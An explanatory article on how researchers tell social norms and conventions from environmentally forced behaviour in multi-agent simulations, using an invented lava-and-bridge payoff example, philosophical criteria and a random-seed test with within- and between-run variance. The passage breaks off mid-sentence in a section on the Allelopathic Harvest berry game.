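# How to tell social norms from behaviour forced by the environment in multi-agent simulations

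## What is the difference between a social norm and a behaviour the environment forces?

A multi-agent simulation is a computer model in which many artificial agents act in one world and affect one another. Researchers use such models to study how a society comes to share habits, such as which side of a path its members walk on, how much each takes from a common store, and what they punish. The agents often end up behaving alike, and the researcher has to work out why. Perhaps the population settled on a social norm or a convention, and a different population would have settled on something else. Or perhaps the simulated world left the agents only one workable option, which each would have chosen even alone.

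The computer scientists Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2023), in *The Effect of Noise on the Emergence of Continuous Norms*, give a compact example of a behaviour that only looks like a norm. If everyone in a population walks over a bridge and nobody walks across lava, that is no norm of bridge-walking, because the bridge is the only viable way over. They call the cause "environmental scaffolding". A plainer name for the result is forced behaviour: behaviour that is an agent's only workable option whatever the other agents do. The philosophers Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, on whose work the example draws, offer everyday relatives of it. Savannah animals gather at the same watering hole in the dry season because water is scarce. Most people open doors with the right hand because most people are right-handed. (The door is a looser case than the lava,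 since the left hand would also work. A bias that people bring with them produces that regularity.)

### The lava world

If we assign payoffs to the bridge and the lava, we can work through the example with numbers. The world and its numbers are invented for illustration.

A river of lava divides a plain, and agents on both sides must keep crossing its only bridge to reach food. An agent is anything in the simulation that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. That rule may be a few lines of code, a neural network that adjusts by trial and error, or a language model that reads a description of the scene. A reward, or payoff, is the number an agent receives for what happens to it, and learning agents change their policies to collect more of it. The environment is the simulated world's layout, its rules and the rewards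 it gives, but not what other agents choose to do. The distinction between norms and forced behaviour depends mostly on that exclusion.

A run is one complete simulation, from its starting state to the behaviour it settles on. Chance affects where the agents start, who meets whom, and which actions a learner tries. The random seed is the number that fixes these chance events, so reusing it replays the same history, and changing it gives a new one under the same rules. The behaviour a run settles on is often an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone.

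In the choice between bridge and lava, reaching the other side is worth 10 and wading through the lava subtracts 100, so an agent gets 10 by taking the bridge and −90 by wading. The gap of 100 is the same whatever the other agents do, and even if there are no other agents. This gives an exact definition of "forced" for agents that seek reward. If r(a, b) is the reward an agent gets when it does a and the others do b, then an action a\* is forced if r(a\*, b) is greater than r(a, b) for every alternative action a and every b. Game theorists call such an action strictly dominant. Everyone taking the bridge is also an equilibrium, since no agent gains by switching to the lava, so finding that a population is at an equilibrium is not enough to tell whether it has a norm.

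Now suppose the bridge is wide enough for two, and agents come from both ends. If two agents who meet both keep to their own left, or both keep to their own right, they pass freely and each gets the full 10. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they meet head-on, lose time, and get 6 each.

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps left** | 10 each | 6 each |
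| **Agent keeps right** | 6 each | 10 each |

"All left" and "all right" are both equilibria, because an agent that switches sides alone gets 6 instead of 10. If a fraction p of the oncoming agents keep left, the average payoff is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p for keeping left and 10 − 4p for keeping right. Keeping left is therefore better when p is above one half and worse when it is below. At exactly one half both choices give 8, and any small change in p makes one side better. An early majority that arose by luck can therefore lead the whole population to keep to the same side, even though no feature of the bridge favours either side. The result is a convention, a shared behaviour that agents follow because others do, where another shared behaviour could also have lasted.

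In the last case, the bridge wears out and stays up only if most agents help repair it, which lowers each helper's payoff by 3. One agent's work makes no noticeable difference. If the others help, an agent that repairs gets 10 − 3 = 7 and an agent that shirks gets 10. If the others don't, the bridge falls and nobody crosses, so a shirker gets 0 and a lone repairer gets −3. Shirking is better by 3 either way. So if the agents can't respond to one another, shirking is dominant, just as taking the bridge was, and a population of shirkers doesn't have a "norm of shirking" either.

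A social norm is a shared standard of approved and disapproved behaviour, upheld by expectations and usually by sanctions. A sanction is a penalty that one agent imposes on another to show disapproval. If agents impose a penalty of 5 on anyone who shirks, shirking yields 5 instead of 10 while repairing yields 7, so the bridge stays up. A sanction applied with probability q is also enough if q is above 0.6, because shirking then yields 10 − 5q on average, which is less than 7.

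The repair case has two complications that matter for interpreting real simulations. First, if punishing shirkers lowers an agent's own payoff, the agent does best to repair and leave the punishing to others, so the arrangement needs some further support. In Anagnou and colleagues' model, for example, an agent that punishes loses a tenth of the damage it does. Second, the penalty of 5 could come from the environment instead of from other agents. If the programmer writes a fine of 5 for shirking into the rules of the world, the payoffs are still 7 and 5, but they now hold whatever the other agents do, at least while the bridge stands. The environment then forces the repairing. Someone who looked only at the agents' behaviour, or even at their rewards, could not tell the two worlds apart.

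About a century ago, Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, noted that people who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain are ordinarily responding to the rain and not to one another. He reserved the term "social action" for conduct that takes account of other people's behaviour. In another of his examples, a collision between two cyclists is like a natural event, but their attempt to avoid each other is social. That attempt is very similar to the wide bridge example. Weber also recognised that copying alone does not settle whether an action is social. Someone who picks up a useful technique by watching a neighbour is responding to facts about the world that the neighbour happened to reveal, whereas someone who copies a fashion is responding to other people. He thought the border between the two was unclear in practice. Social action is also a far wider category than norms,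 so the umbrella example helps only to rule out behaviour that is not a norm.

### Four criteria for a convention or a norm

Later writers have proposed criteria for what counts as social under Weber's distinction. Four of these recur in work on artificial agents, though researchers usually pay little attention to the differences between them.

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) began the modern discussion. Its central idea is that a convention has a live alternative. In a later restatement, quoted by van Tiel and Geurts in *Conventions, coordination, and arbitrariness* (2022), Lewis speaks of "some alternative regularity which could have served instead", and adds that it would have kept itself going in the same way once started. This second condition matters because wading into lava is, in a weak sense, an alternative to using the bridge, but a population of waders would not keep itself going.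 Van Tiel and Geurts exclude eating, breathing and walking upright from the conventions because they lack an alternative. One of Lewis's own examples does have one. In Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents fell into the habit that the original caller rang back while the other waited. The reverse habit would have worked just as well, but it would not have worked for both to ring or both to wait.

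Lewis required much more than this. *Measuring Conventionality*, by the philosopher O'Connor (2020), lists his conditions. Members of the group must conform, expect the others to conform, prefer to conform when the others do, and prefer that every other member conform too. They must also have similar preferences over the possible equilibria, and all this must be common knowledge among them. A simulated agent with a few adjustable numbers has no knowledge of what others know. But O'Connor points out that in models of evolution and learning, a population can reach and hold one of several equilibria without such knowledge. The idea that a population settles on one of several possible equilibria is the part of Lewis's account that simulation researchers have mostly kept.

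By Lewis's criterion, the wide bridge has a convention and the lava crossing has none. The repair case is harder to classify. Universal shirking can last, so there is an alternative to repairing the bridge, but it hardly "serves instead", since the bridge falls down. Lewis was also concerned with situations in which people's interests largely coincide, whereas without sanctions, every agent in the repair case would rather the others did the work.

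The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms in terms of preferences. *Human and nonhuman norms* (Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra, 2024) summarises her view that a social norm is a rule individuals prefer to follow provided they believe that most people in their reference network (the people whose conduct matters to them) follow it, and that most of those people think they ought to follow it. Bicchieri calls the belief about what people do an empirical expectation and the belief about what they approve of a normative expectation. Empirical expectations alone are enough for people to prefer to follow a convention.

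An agent's preference for the bridge over the lava is unconditional. On the wide bridge, an agent prefers the left only if it has the empirical expectation that others keep left, and an agent alone there gets 10 on either side. Repair is the kind of case Bicchieri mainly had in mind. She argues that social norms turn situations of mixed motives, in which individual and common interests conflict, into coordination problems. An agent gets 7 for repairing and 5 for shirking among agents who repair and sanction, but −3 for repairing and 0 for shirking among agents who do neither. Each pattern is now best for an agent that expects the others to follow it, as with left and right, although everybody does much better when all repair and sanction. An agent that stops expecting others to comply goes back to shirking.

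Bicchieri's distinction is easy to apply to a simulation by comparing what agents do in company with what they would do alone. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, put 24 learning agents in a field of berries of five colours. Each agent earns a reward of 2 for eating its favourite colour and 1 for any other, and it can replant berries in a colour of its choice. Berries ripen faster when more of them share a colour, so all the agents gain if the field becomes uniform, but they differ over which colour it should be. The researchers call it a convention when agents plant a colour other than the one their own taste would predict.

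Ruth Millikan defines a convention by its history, as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) adopts this criterion for both people and AI systems. To reproduce a pattern is to behave in a way that derives from earlier behaviour, so that if the earlier behaviour had been different, the copy would have been different too. This can happen without deliberate imitation, as when a driver keeps left to avoid oncoming cars or a factory cuts nuts to fit the bolts already in use. The criterion excludes anything people copy because it works better than the alternatives, or because they know of no other way. Leibo and colleagues observe that skills often spread by social learning, and that this does not make them conventional.

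They also apply the criterion to a single agent's memory in a thought experiment. An agent says "hello" when it meets someone, and every "hello" it remembers, its own and other people's, is replaced with "duck duck duck". If the agent is convention-sensitive, it becomes less likely to say "hello" than before, and more likely to say "duck duck duck" than "hello". In their fuller version, the probability of the new greeting also rises with the share of memories edited. On the wide bridge, an agent whose memories of "left" all become "right" should switch sides. At the lava, an agent that can feel the heat should not wade in because of a false memory of others wading happily.

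The lava case in that thought experiment is less clear, however, because a person can learn that fire burns by hearing about it from others, as Leibo and colleagues note. An agent that knew about the lava only from others might well follow its edited memories for a short time. Its policy would then be sensitive to precedent, even though avoiding the lava is the only policy that can survive in that world. The memory edit therefore tests how an agent acquired its behaviour, which is slightly different from testing whether the environment would have allowed another.

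Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and political scientist Barry Weingast describe communities that share a way of classifying actions as acceptable or punishable, and whose members enforce it by punishing violators themselves. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) builds on their 2012 work with a model in which a group announces rules and relies entirely on voluntary punishment by third parties, meaning members the violation did not directly harm. Announcing rules is not enough to give them authority. *Normative Modules* (2024) describes agents that must work out which of the institutions classifying behaviour in their community has authority, meaning that an agent that follows its classifications avoids punishment. In an experiment with one institution that lacked this authority, an agent learned to disregard its classifications when more background agents were present.

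By this criterion, repair is the clear case of a norm, because the agents classify shirking as wrong and act on that classification. Avoiding the lava needs no enforcers. Keeping to one side of the wide bridge doesn't either, because meeting head-on already penalises the agents, although a population might come to scold those who walk on the wrong side.

| Criterion | Taking the bridge over the lava | Keeping left on the wide bridge | Repairing the bridge |
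|---|---|---|---|
| Live alternative (Lewis) | No; wading could not last | Yes; keeping right | Doubtful; shirking can last, but the bridge falls |
| Preference conditional on others (Bicchieri) | No | Yes, on what others do | Yes, on what others do and approve |
| Weight of precedent (Millikan) | No | Yes | Yes for the sanctioning; not necessarily for the repairing |
| Classification backed by sanctions (Hadfield and Weingast) | No | Not required | Yes |

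### Where the criteria come apart

All four criteria rule out the lava crossing as a social norm. This makes it a good example, but it can also mislead, because most behaviours in simulations are less clear-cut.

If the agents in the lava world began to punish anyone who stepped towards the lava, they would have a rule, a shared classification and enforcement, so they would meet Hadfield and Weingast's criterion. Yet only one version of the rule is sensible, because a population that punished agents for using the bridge would not last long. Leibo and colleagues give a more natural example in skilled woodworking. People praise good joinery and criticise bad, but the carpenter's technique also has to produce a chair that stands up. They call such behaviour normative but not conventional. They reserve "normative" for behaviour that a widespread and conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages,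 and they use "sanction" more loosely than in the repair case, to mean any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval.

At the other extreme, a sanctioned rule may have no practical content. *Legible Normativity* calls a rule "silly" if one agent's compliance gives no direct material benefit to any other agent. In its simulations, groups with many silly rules were less likely to collapse after an unfounded shock to their members' beliefs about the number of punishers, provided the rules were not too burdensome to follow and enforce. A researcher who observes sanctions can therefore conclude that other agents are maintaining a behaviour, but not whether they could have maintained a different one.

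Conventions don't need sanctions. Manufacturers may stop making a bolt with an odd thread without anyone disapproving of it, and people measure in centimetres because their rulers and all the earlier measurements are in centimetres. *Social rules for agent systems* (2020) uses a busy pedestrian street to show when a convention becomes a social norm. People there keep right because it is easier when everyone else does. If keeping right had become a social norm, someone alone in the street in the middle of the night might still keep right. This example fits poorly with a purely behavioural reading of Bicchieri's criterion, since a walker who keeps right in an empty street behaves as if the preference were unconditional. To tell whether it is, one would have to know what the walker believes other people approve of, or find out what the walker does after moving to a town where everyone keeps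 left.

Some behaviours depend on other agents but still have only one possible outcome. *Normative Feeling* (Anagnou, Polani and Salge, 2024) describes agents that compete for a shared resource. If one takes more, the others must take more before the resource runs out. The pressure is social because each agent is reacting to the rest, but every population ends up with its members taking as much as they can. The paper calls this "social scaffolding" and does not count it as a norm. It defines a norm as a behavioural regularity in a community that is maintained by social processes and is one of several equilibria possible while environmental conditions stay constant.

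That definition is deliberately narrower than the one it is based on. Westra and Andrews require only a pattern of behavioural conformity within a community that is socially maintained, meaning that others respond in ways that give an incentive to conform. Andrews and colleagues accept that, by this definition, Mormon crickets have norms, since they march in swarms and eat any member that falls out of line. They defend the breadth because a strict definition would prejudge which animals have norms. That is reasonable for comparative psychology, but the narrower definition is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a simulated society could have turned out otherwise, because the crickets' incentive to keep marching does not show that a swarm had any other way to live.

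These usages are all valid, but readers need to know which one a study adopts. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) observes that the literature often blurs conventions and social norms, then uses the two terms interchangeably because it studies how a minority behaviour spreads through a population. A paper on "norm emergence" may therefore include no approval, disapproval or punishment. By contrast, *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) has agents infer and pass on a community's rules, with no sanctions in its experiments. It separates two functions that sanctions have elsewhere, which are to provide evidence that a norm exists and to give agents a motive to comply with it.

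### Why the difference matters to people who build simulations

A forced behaviour carries no information about how norms form. Suppose a designer runs the lava world, sees every agent using the bridge after a short period of learning, and reports that a norm of bridge use has emerged. A single agent would have learned to use the bridge too. Varying the number of agents, their memory or their willingness to punish would teach the designer nothing about norms, because none of these caused the agents to use the bridge.

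Claims about learning norms have the same problem. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that new actors who join a population will adopt its existing norms. A newcomer to the lava world would seem to support this by taking the bridge like everyone else, but it would take the bridge in an empty world too, because what it has learned about is the lava. This is one reason to test agents on rules that they could not work out from the physical setting or from general knowledge, as *NormGym* (2026) does with arbitrary rules that differ between communities.

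The opposite mistake, taking a convention for a forced behaviour, also causes problems, because the designer will expect the behaviour to persist whichever agents meet. Agents trained to keep left on the wide bridge score 10 at every meeting with one another, but only 6 when they meet agents from a population that keeps right. Changing the layout or the rewards, the usual fix for a forced behaviour, would not be the obvious fix here, where more than half of the agents would have to switch sides together.

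The wide bridge example also suggests a way to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart without looking inside the agents. The usual method is the seed test, in which researchers repeat the simulation with different random seeds to see whether runs settle on different average behaviours. In the lava example, every run should settle on using the bridge, whereas in the wide bridge example some runs should settle on the left side and others on the right.

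## How does the test with different random seeds work?

The seed test combines a finding about each run with a comparison between runs. Anagnou and colleagues, who set it out alongside the bridge-and-lava example, require first that a behaviour converges and stabilises, so that the agents in a run become more alike and their average stops moving. Only then does a difference between the runs' averages count. In practice the test has six steps:

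1. Choose a behaviour and express it as a number, such as the share of crossings on which agents keep left.
2. Fix the environment, and also the number of agents and the way they learn.
3. Give each run a new random seed.
4. Let each run continue until the behaviour is stable.
5. Compute the average behaviour of all the agents in each run over a final stretch of time.
6. Compare the averages of the runs, using the differences between agents within a run as a yardstick.

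The arithmetic is easy. Most of the difficulty is in choosing what to measure, knowing what the seed changes, and deciding when a run has settled.

### Choosing what to measure

A measure is useful only if its value would differ between conventions. Average reward and the number of head-on meetings are not useful on the wide bridge, because both are the same under either convention.

Other bad measures are harder to spot. Suppose the bridge runs from south to north, and the researcher records whether agents use the western or eastern half. Agents who keep left walk on the western half going north and on the eastern half coming back. If traffic is equal in both directions, half of all crossings are on the western side whichever convention the population has settled on. Every run would average one half, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that all the runs had turned out alike.

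Köster and colleagues call a suitable measure a signature and set three conditions for it. The agents' behaviour must cause it. Adding a free-rider, an agent that takes the benefits and does none of the work, must not change it. And it must take a different extreme value at each equilibrium. For their field of coloured berries, they use the proportion of berries in each colour. The field is all red at one equilibrium and all blue at another. The share of crossings on the left meets the third condition because it is 1 at one equilibrium and 0 at the other.

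Some behaviours vary by degree. Anagnou and colleagues, for example, measure how much each agent tries to take from a shared store on its turn. Their runs can settle anywhere along a range, so the averages need not fall into two separate groups.

### What the seed changes

A simulation's random numbers determine which agents meet, which actions a learner tries, and the initial connection strengths of each agent's neural network. In some programs they also determine the map. A new seed changes all of these at once unless the programmer seeds them separately.

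On the wide bridge, the seed affects the outcome mainly by creating an early majority that other agents then join. If 24 agents begin by picking a side at random, they split 12 to 12 in only 16% of runs. In the rest, one side starts ahead, although later chance events can reverse a narrow lead. The environment is identical in all these runs, so it cannot be the reason some end on the left and others on the right.

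That reasoning fails if the seed also determines the layout. Suppose a boulder blocks the right half of the bridge on some maps and the left half on others. Runs would then split between left and right, but only because each map left one side open. Some programs do tie layout to the seed. In the maze experiments of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, the seed determines both the initial network and the agent's training levels. Layout can also affect how many norms form. *Paths to Diversity* simulates agents that tend to conform to what they see others do. An irregular layout helped several descriptive norms (regularities in what people do) to form in one population, whereas a regular grid led to uniform behaviour.

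The simplest remedy is to use the same map for every run, but the result then applies only to that map. To test more maps, a researcher can vary the layout separately, for example by running 20 seeds on each of five maps. The layout can't explain why runs on the same map settle on different averages, but if runs agree on each map and differ from map to map, the layout is probably the reason.

Simulations with language models need the same care over the wording of the agents' instructions. *ODD+LLM* (2026), which proposes a standard for documenting such simulations, reran a published game in which agents try to agree on a name, using 20 seeds for each version of the instructions. Under the original instructions, different populations settled on different names. When the instructions were written in the first person, all 20 populations settled on the same name. A researcher who varied the wording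 along with the seed would have attributed to chance a difference that the wording helped to cause.

The seed also has to vary something that can affect the outcome. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, all the ordinary agents start with one behaviour and a committed minority with another. The minority's positions in the network vary randomly, but the majority starts with the same behaviour in every run. In many of the configurations, the minority's behaviour always took over if the run lasted long enough. The final averages of those runs would therefore show no difference between seeds, even though the model is about one convention replacing another.

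### Deciding when a run has settled

Averages from unfinished runs can differ just because some populations change more slowly than others. If two populations are both moving towards the left, their averages may be 0.6 and 0.9 when the researcher stops the runs. The researcher can check for this by comparing each run's average over two successive periods and by letting a few runs continue for much longer.

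Anagnou and colleagues' own model shows why the longer runs are worthwhile. In their first experiments, the agents' traits seemed to settle after about 200 steps. After correcting an error in the code that mutates the traits of newborn agents, they ran the model for 10,000 steps. The runs still reached different levels, but the amount that agents took rose slowly throughout. Taking more helps an agent to reproduce, and each increase was too small, compared with the existing variation between agents, to attract much extra punishment. The main result held after the correction, but the slow rise leaves some doubt about whether the populations would stay different indefinitely. In another version of the model, which adds random noise to the agents' behaviour, the averages never became steady. Those runs fail the first condition of the test, so differences between them at any one moment are little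 evidence of norms.

Populations can also change after they settle. Köster and colleagues found that longer training sometimes moved a population from one stable state to another. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, the economist Young (2015) describes a similar pattern in human history, in which long periods without change end in a burst of activity as a new norm displaces the old one. Averaging over such a switch gives an intermediate value at which the population never settled, so it is better to report the switch.

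Some runs reach the time limit before the agents settle on an action. In *On the emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) simulated 100 agents that met in pairs and got 1 for choosing the same action and −1 for choosing differently. In one experiment, more than 85% of the agents had agreed on an action after 800 iterations in 3,010 of 4,000 trials. They had proved that agents using their learning rule always reach a convention eventually in games of this kind, so the other 990 trials were unfinished rather than a third outcome. Without such a proof, a researcher who dropped the unfinished runs might be discarding an outcome that takes longer to reach.

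### Twenty runs of the lava world

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher runs the wide-bridge version of the lava world 20 times with 24 agents. The map and rewards stay the same, but each run uses a different random seed. Once the behaviour is steady, the researcher records each agent's next 100 crossings.

In all 20 runs, every agent takes the bridge on every crossing. Agents cross on the left 97% of the time in 11 of the runs and 3% of the time in the other 9. The exceptions in each group are crossings on which an agent swerves around a slower one.

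Pooling all the crossings hides the split. The pooled mean is (11 × 0.97 + 9 × 0.03) / 20 = 0.547, which on its own would suggest that agents have a slight tendency to keep left, at about 55% of the time. That does not describe any of the 20 runs. Adding a confidence interval does not help, because the usual 99% interval for the mean, 0.24 to 0.85, contains none of the run averages.

The run averages vary much more than they would if the agents ignored one another. They fall into two groups 0.94 apart, with 55% of the runs in one and 45% in the other, so their standard deviation is 0.94 × √(0.55 × 0.45), or about 0.47. (Dividing by 19 instead of 20, as is usual when estimating from a sample, gives 0.48.) If each of the 24 agents tossed a coin to pick a side and then stuck to it, the standard deviation would be √(0.25 / 24), or about 0.10, and nearly all run averages would fall between 0.3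 and 0.7. The chance that at least 23 of the 24 agents would pick the left in a given run is about 1.5 in a million.

If we widen the bridge until agents never get in each other's way, each agent gets 10 on either side whatever the others do, and forms its own habit. Within each run, about half of the agents keep left and half keep right, so each run's average is about one half, give or take 0.10. The pooled mean is much the same as before, but this population has no convention about sides, and the environment has not forced the agents to use a particular one.

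An average of one half can also come from a population whose agents all behave in nearly the same way. Suppose the planks near both rails are rotten, so everyone walks down the middle. If the researcher measures position from 0 at one rail to 1 at the other, every run again averages 0.5, but the agents within a run hardly differ. We therefore need to look at the variation within runs as well as the averages.

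### Comparing the variation within and between runs

Score each crossing 1 if the agent keeps left and 0 if it keeps right. Let W be the variance of these scores within a run, averaged over all the runs, and let B be the variance of the run averages. When all runs contain the same number of crossings, W and B add up to the total variance of the pooled scores. The share of the variation that lies between runs is then

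R = B / (W + B).

In the wide-bridge example, the variance within each run is 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.029, and the variance between runs is about 0.47 squared, or 0.219. R is therefore 0.219 / 0.248 = 0.88, so 88% of the variation in which side agents use is between runs.

Even if agents choose independently, the expected value of R is above zero, because 24 coin tosses rarely split exactly evenly. It is about 1/N for N agents, or 0.04 for 24 agents. For data that don't fit this simple case, researchers can estimate the baseline by randomly shuffling the agents among the runs and computing R again.

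| Invented example | Variance within runs (W) | Standard deviation of run averages | Share of variance between runs (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the bridge over the lava | 0 | 0 | Undefined; there is no variation |
| Choosing a side on the wide bridge | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Choosing a side when agents never meet | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

R can be misleading on its own. If everyone walks exactly 1.50 metres from the rail in some runs and 1.51 metres in others, R is 1, although the difference is trivial. The spread of the run averages, in the behaviour's own units, shows whether the difference is large enough to matter.

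*Normative Feeling*, by Anagnou and colleagues, uses the same two quantities, W and B, to compare agents that only compete for a resource with agents that can also punish one another for taking too much. Each version was run 1,000 times. The variation within a population fell from 0.29 at the start to 0.005 under competition and 0.076 under punishment. The variation between run averages was 0.002 under competition and 0.038 under punishment. Unlike the competing populations, the punishing ones settled at many different levels. The paper labels all these figures as variances, but they may be standard deviations, because the agents' starting values were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.29. The figures are therefore not a safe basis for calculating R, though the contrast between the two versions is clear either way.

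Uniformity within groups and differences between them are also familiar in human societies. Young, who uses "social norm" broadly enough to include conventions, calls this pattern local conformity and global diversity. Chance plays a large part in how norms develop, so communities that seldom interact can end up with different norms even if they are otherwise similar. For example, Young notes that the standard treatment for certain medical conditions varies markedly between regions of the United States, even where the costs of the procedures do not differ significantly. Separate runs of a simulation are like communities that never interact, but the researcher can make their environments identical, which is impossible with regions of a country.

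Young separately uses the term "compression" for cases where individual choices vary less than one would otherwise expect. For example, a change in American law in the early 1960s gave people about the same expected benefits whether they retired at 62, at 65 or in between, but retirements continued to bunch at 65 until well into the 1990s. Compression alone would not distinguish a norm from a forced behaviour, since the lava compresses the agents' choice of route completely. Forced behaviour differs from a norm in that it lacks diversity between groups.

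A single run can show both parts of the pattern if its population consists of several communities. *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (Abeywickrama, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) applies two measures from earlier work by Hu and Leung to simulated traffic. Conformity measures how strong the local conventions are, and diversity measures how much actions vary across the whole system. Using a single run saves computing time, but comparing communities is less informative than comparing runs unless the communities face the same conditions and have little contact.

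### Adoption thresholds

Many studies of norm emergence instead test whether enough agents have adopted the same behaviour. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite Kittock's rule that a norm has emerged when at least 90% of agents choose the same action. Anagnou and colleagues give 80% as an example of a typical cut-off. Shoham and Tennenholtz used 85% in some experiments and 95% in others, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* records how long it takes to reach 100%.

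The exact threshold is often unimportant. Shoham and Tennenholtz report that other thresholds did not change their qualitative results. On the wide bridge, a share of 97% passes all of these thresholds except full adoption.

But taking the bridge over the lava passes all of these thresholds, because a threshold measures uniformity within a run, and both forced behaviours and conventions are uniform in that sense. This causes little trouble in Shoham and Tennenholtz's study because they chose a game with two known equilibria, and the only open questions were whether and how fast the agents would reach one. It matters more in a complicated world where the researcher does not know the alternatives in advance.

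Some ways of counting also discard information that the seed test needs. If the researcher records only the share of agents that choose the most popular action, the result on the wide bridge is 97% in all 20 runs, and the 11 runs on the left can't be distinguished from the 9 on the right. The researcher therefore has to record which action was most popular.

### How many runs are enough?

The 20 runs contain 480 agents and 48,000 crossings, but the agents in a run influence one another, so there are only 20 independent outcomes for which side the agents settle on. Adding agents or recording more crossings makes each run's average more precise but doesn't add independent outcomes, so the run is the proper unit for the comparison. *ODD+LLM* calls for authors to state both the number of replications and the unit over which they report variance.

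If two conventions are equally likely, the chance that n runs all settle on the same one is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is about 6% for 5 runs and 0.2% for 10. Ten runs are therefore plenty to detect a convention like the one on the wide bridge.

When some alternatives are less likely than others, the test needs more runs to find the rare ones. If an alternative has a chance p of appearing in each run, the probability that it appears in none of n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing it, the researcher needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) runs, rounded up.

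| Chance of the alternative in each run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The same formula also applies when all runs agree. If 20 runs produce no alternative, the result is still compatible, at the 95% level, with an alternative that has a chance of up to about 14% per run. This limit falls to about 3% after 100 runs and about 0.3% after 1,000, but it never reaches zero.

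The number of runs varies a good deal between published studies. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, ran 20 seeds in one game and 10 in another. They also plotted a thin line for each seed beside the mean to show whether the runs stay close to it or diverge. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated online forum 30 times with identical parameters and criticised earlier studies for relying on single runs. It argues that researchers should describe the variation between runs instead of averaging it away, because chance interactions can make the same simulation develop differently.

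Simulations with language models are expensive, and some studies use fewer runs. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulates a society of agents with different moral types, running the main version 8 times and each of three variants 4 times. It sensibly counts which types survived in each run instead of reporting only an average. Still, if two outcomes were equally likely, all 4 runs of a variant would end the same way one time in eight, and 4 runs would miss an outcome with a 10% chance about two times in three.

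At the other extreme, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* trained 512 agents on one task, changing only the seed. Some agents behaved unusually, many of them in ways that no other agent did. If an outcome has a 1 in 512 chance of occurring in each run, a set of 20 runs would include it only about 4% of the time.

Estimating how often each outcome occurs also takes more runs than showing that both can occur. With 11 of the 20 invented runs ending on the left, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of that outcome is about 32% to 77%, so the 11-to-9 split is no evidence that the environment favours the left. Likewise, one name won 35% of the 20 baseline runs in *ODD+LLM*, which is compatible with an even chance. *ODD+LLM* suggests that randomness at this sample size is the likely reason the name did not win more often. Narrowing the interval to about ten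 percentage points either side of the estimate would take nearly 100 runs.

Mathematical analysis can sometimes find outcomes that the runs miss. *Modeling the Emergence and Convergence of Norms* notes that even many simulations may miss rare outcomes, and instead derives all the norms to which a population playing a coordination game can converge. The payoff table for the wide bridge is a similar analysis on a small scale. Such calculations are rarely feasible for neural networks on a large map. Agents may also never reach a calculated equilibrium from where they start, so runs would still be useful.

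### What a positive result shows

Finding an alternative takes far less evidence than ruling one out. If 19 runs had settled on the left and one on the right, that one run would show that the right was possible, provided it was stable and not caused by a programming error. The researcher can check both conditions by replaying the run from its seed.

However, the result does not show what keeps the agents on their side. The 512 agents in *Colour versus Shape* came to differ in their preferences and abilities, although each was learning an individual task and had no society to conform to. Similarly, a group of agents controlled by one shared network could all keep left in one run and all keep right in another because of a quirk in what the network had learned. The split between 11 runs and 9 shows only that these agents, in this environment, could reach more than one stable outcome.

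## What have experiments with learning agents found?

The payoff table for the wide bridge shows its two outcomes. Most simulated worlds have no such table, because the agents see a patch of coloured squares, move one step at a time and learn by trial and error what earns a reward. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and their collaborators published three studies of conventions and norms in worlds like this, and later work followed their pattern. Each agent has its own neural network, which starts with random settings, so at first the agent can't recognise a rule or even tell a berry from another agent.

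The studies differ in how much the designers decided in advance. In one, the designers let a population settle on a colour of berry to plant. In another, they chose which berry was forbidden, and the agents learned how to enforce the ban. In the third, the agents had to work out what to punish. These choices affect what a comparison between runs with different random seeds can show.

### Why a field of one colour lasts

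Köster and colleagues introduced Allelopathic Harvest, a game set in a field of coloured berries, in 2020. The field has 685 plants, 137 in each of five colours, and none is ripe at the start. Each of the 24 agents sees only the squares near it. It can eat ripe berries, replant unripe ones, and fire a "zapping" beam that removes another agent from the game for 200 steps. Replanting takes time the agent could spend eating.

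Vinitsky and colleagues later used a version of the game with a simpler growth rule, which makes it easy to calculate how much faster berries ripen when they share a colour. It has 384 plants in three colours, and at each step a plant produces a berry with a probability of 0.0000025 times the number of plants of its colour. If r, g and b are the numbers of red, green and blue plants, and agents eat the berries as soon as they ripen, the field yields about

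0.0000025 × (r² + g² + b²)

berries per step. With 128 plants of each colour, that is 0.12 berries per step. If all 384 plants are the same colour, it is 0.37, or three times as many. In the original game, the chance of ripening rises more steeply still, so a uniform field is even more valuable.

One might still expect an agent that prefers blue to plant a little of it for itself in an all-red field. Köster and colleagues prove that this does not pay. Suppose that a colour with a share m of the field yields F(m), and that one agent can convert a small share δ to its favourite colour, which it values t times as much as the common one. It gains tF(δ) and loses F(1) − F(1 − δ), so it does better to leave the field alone if

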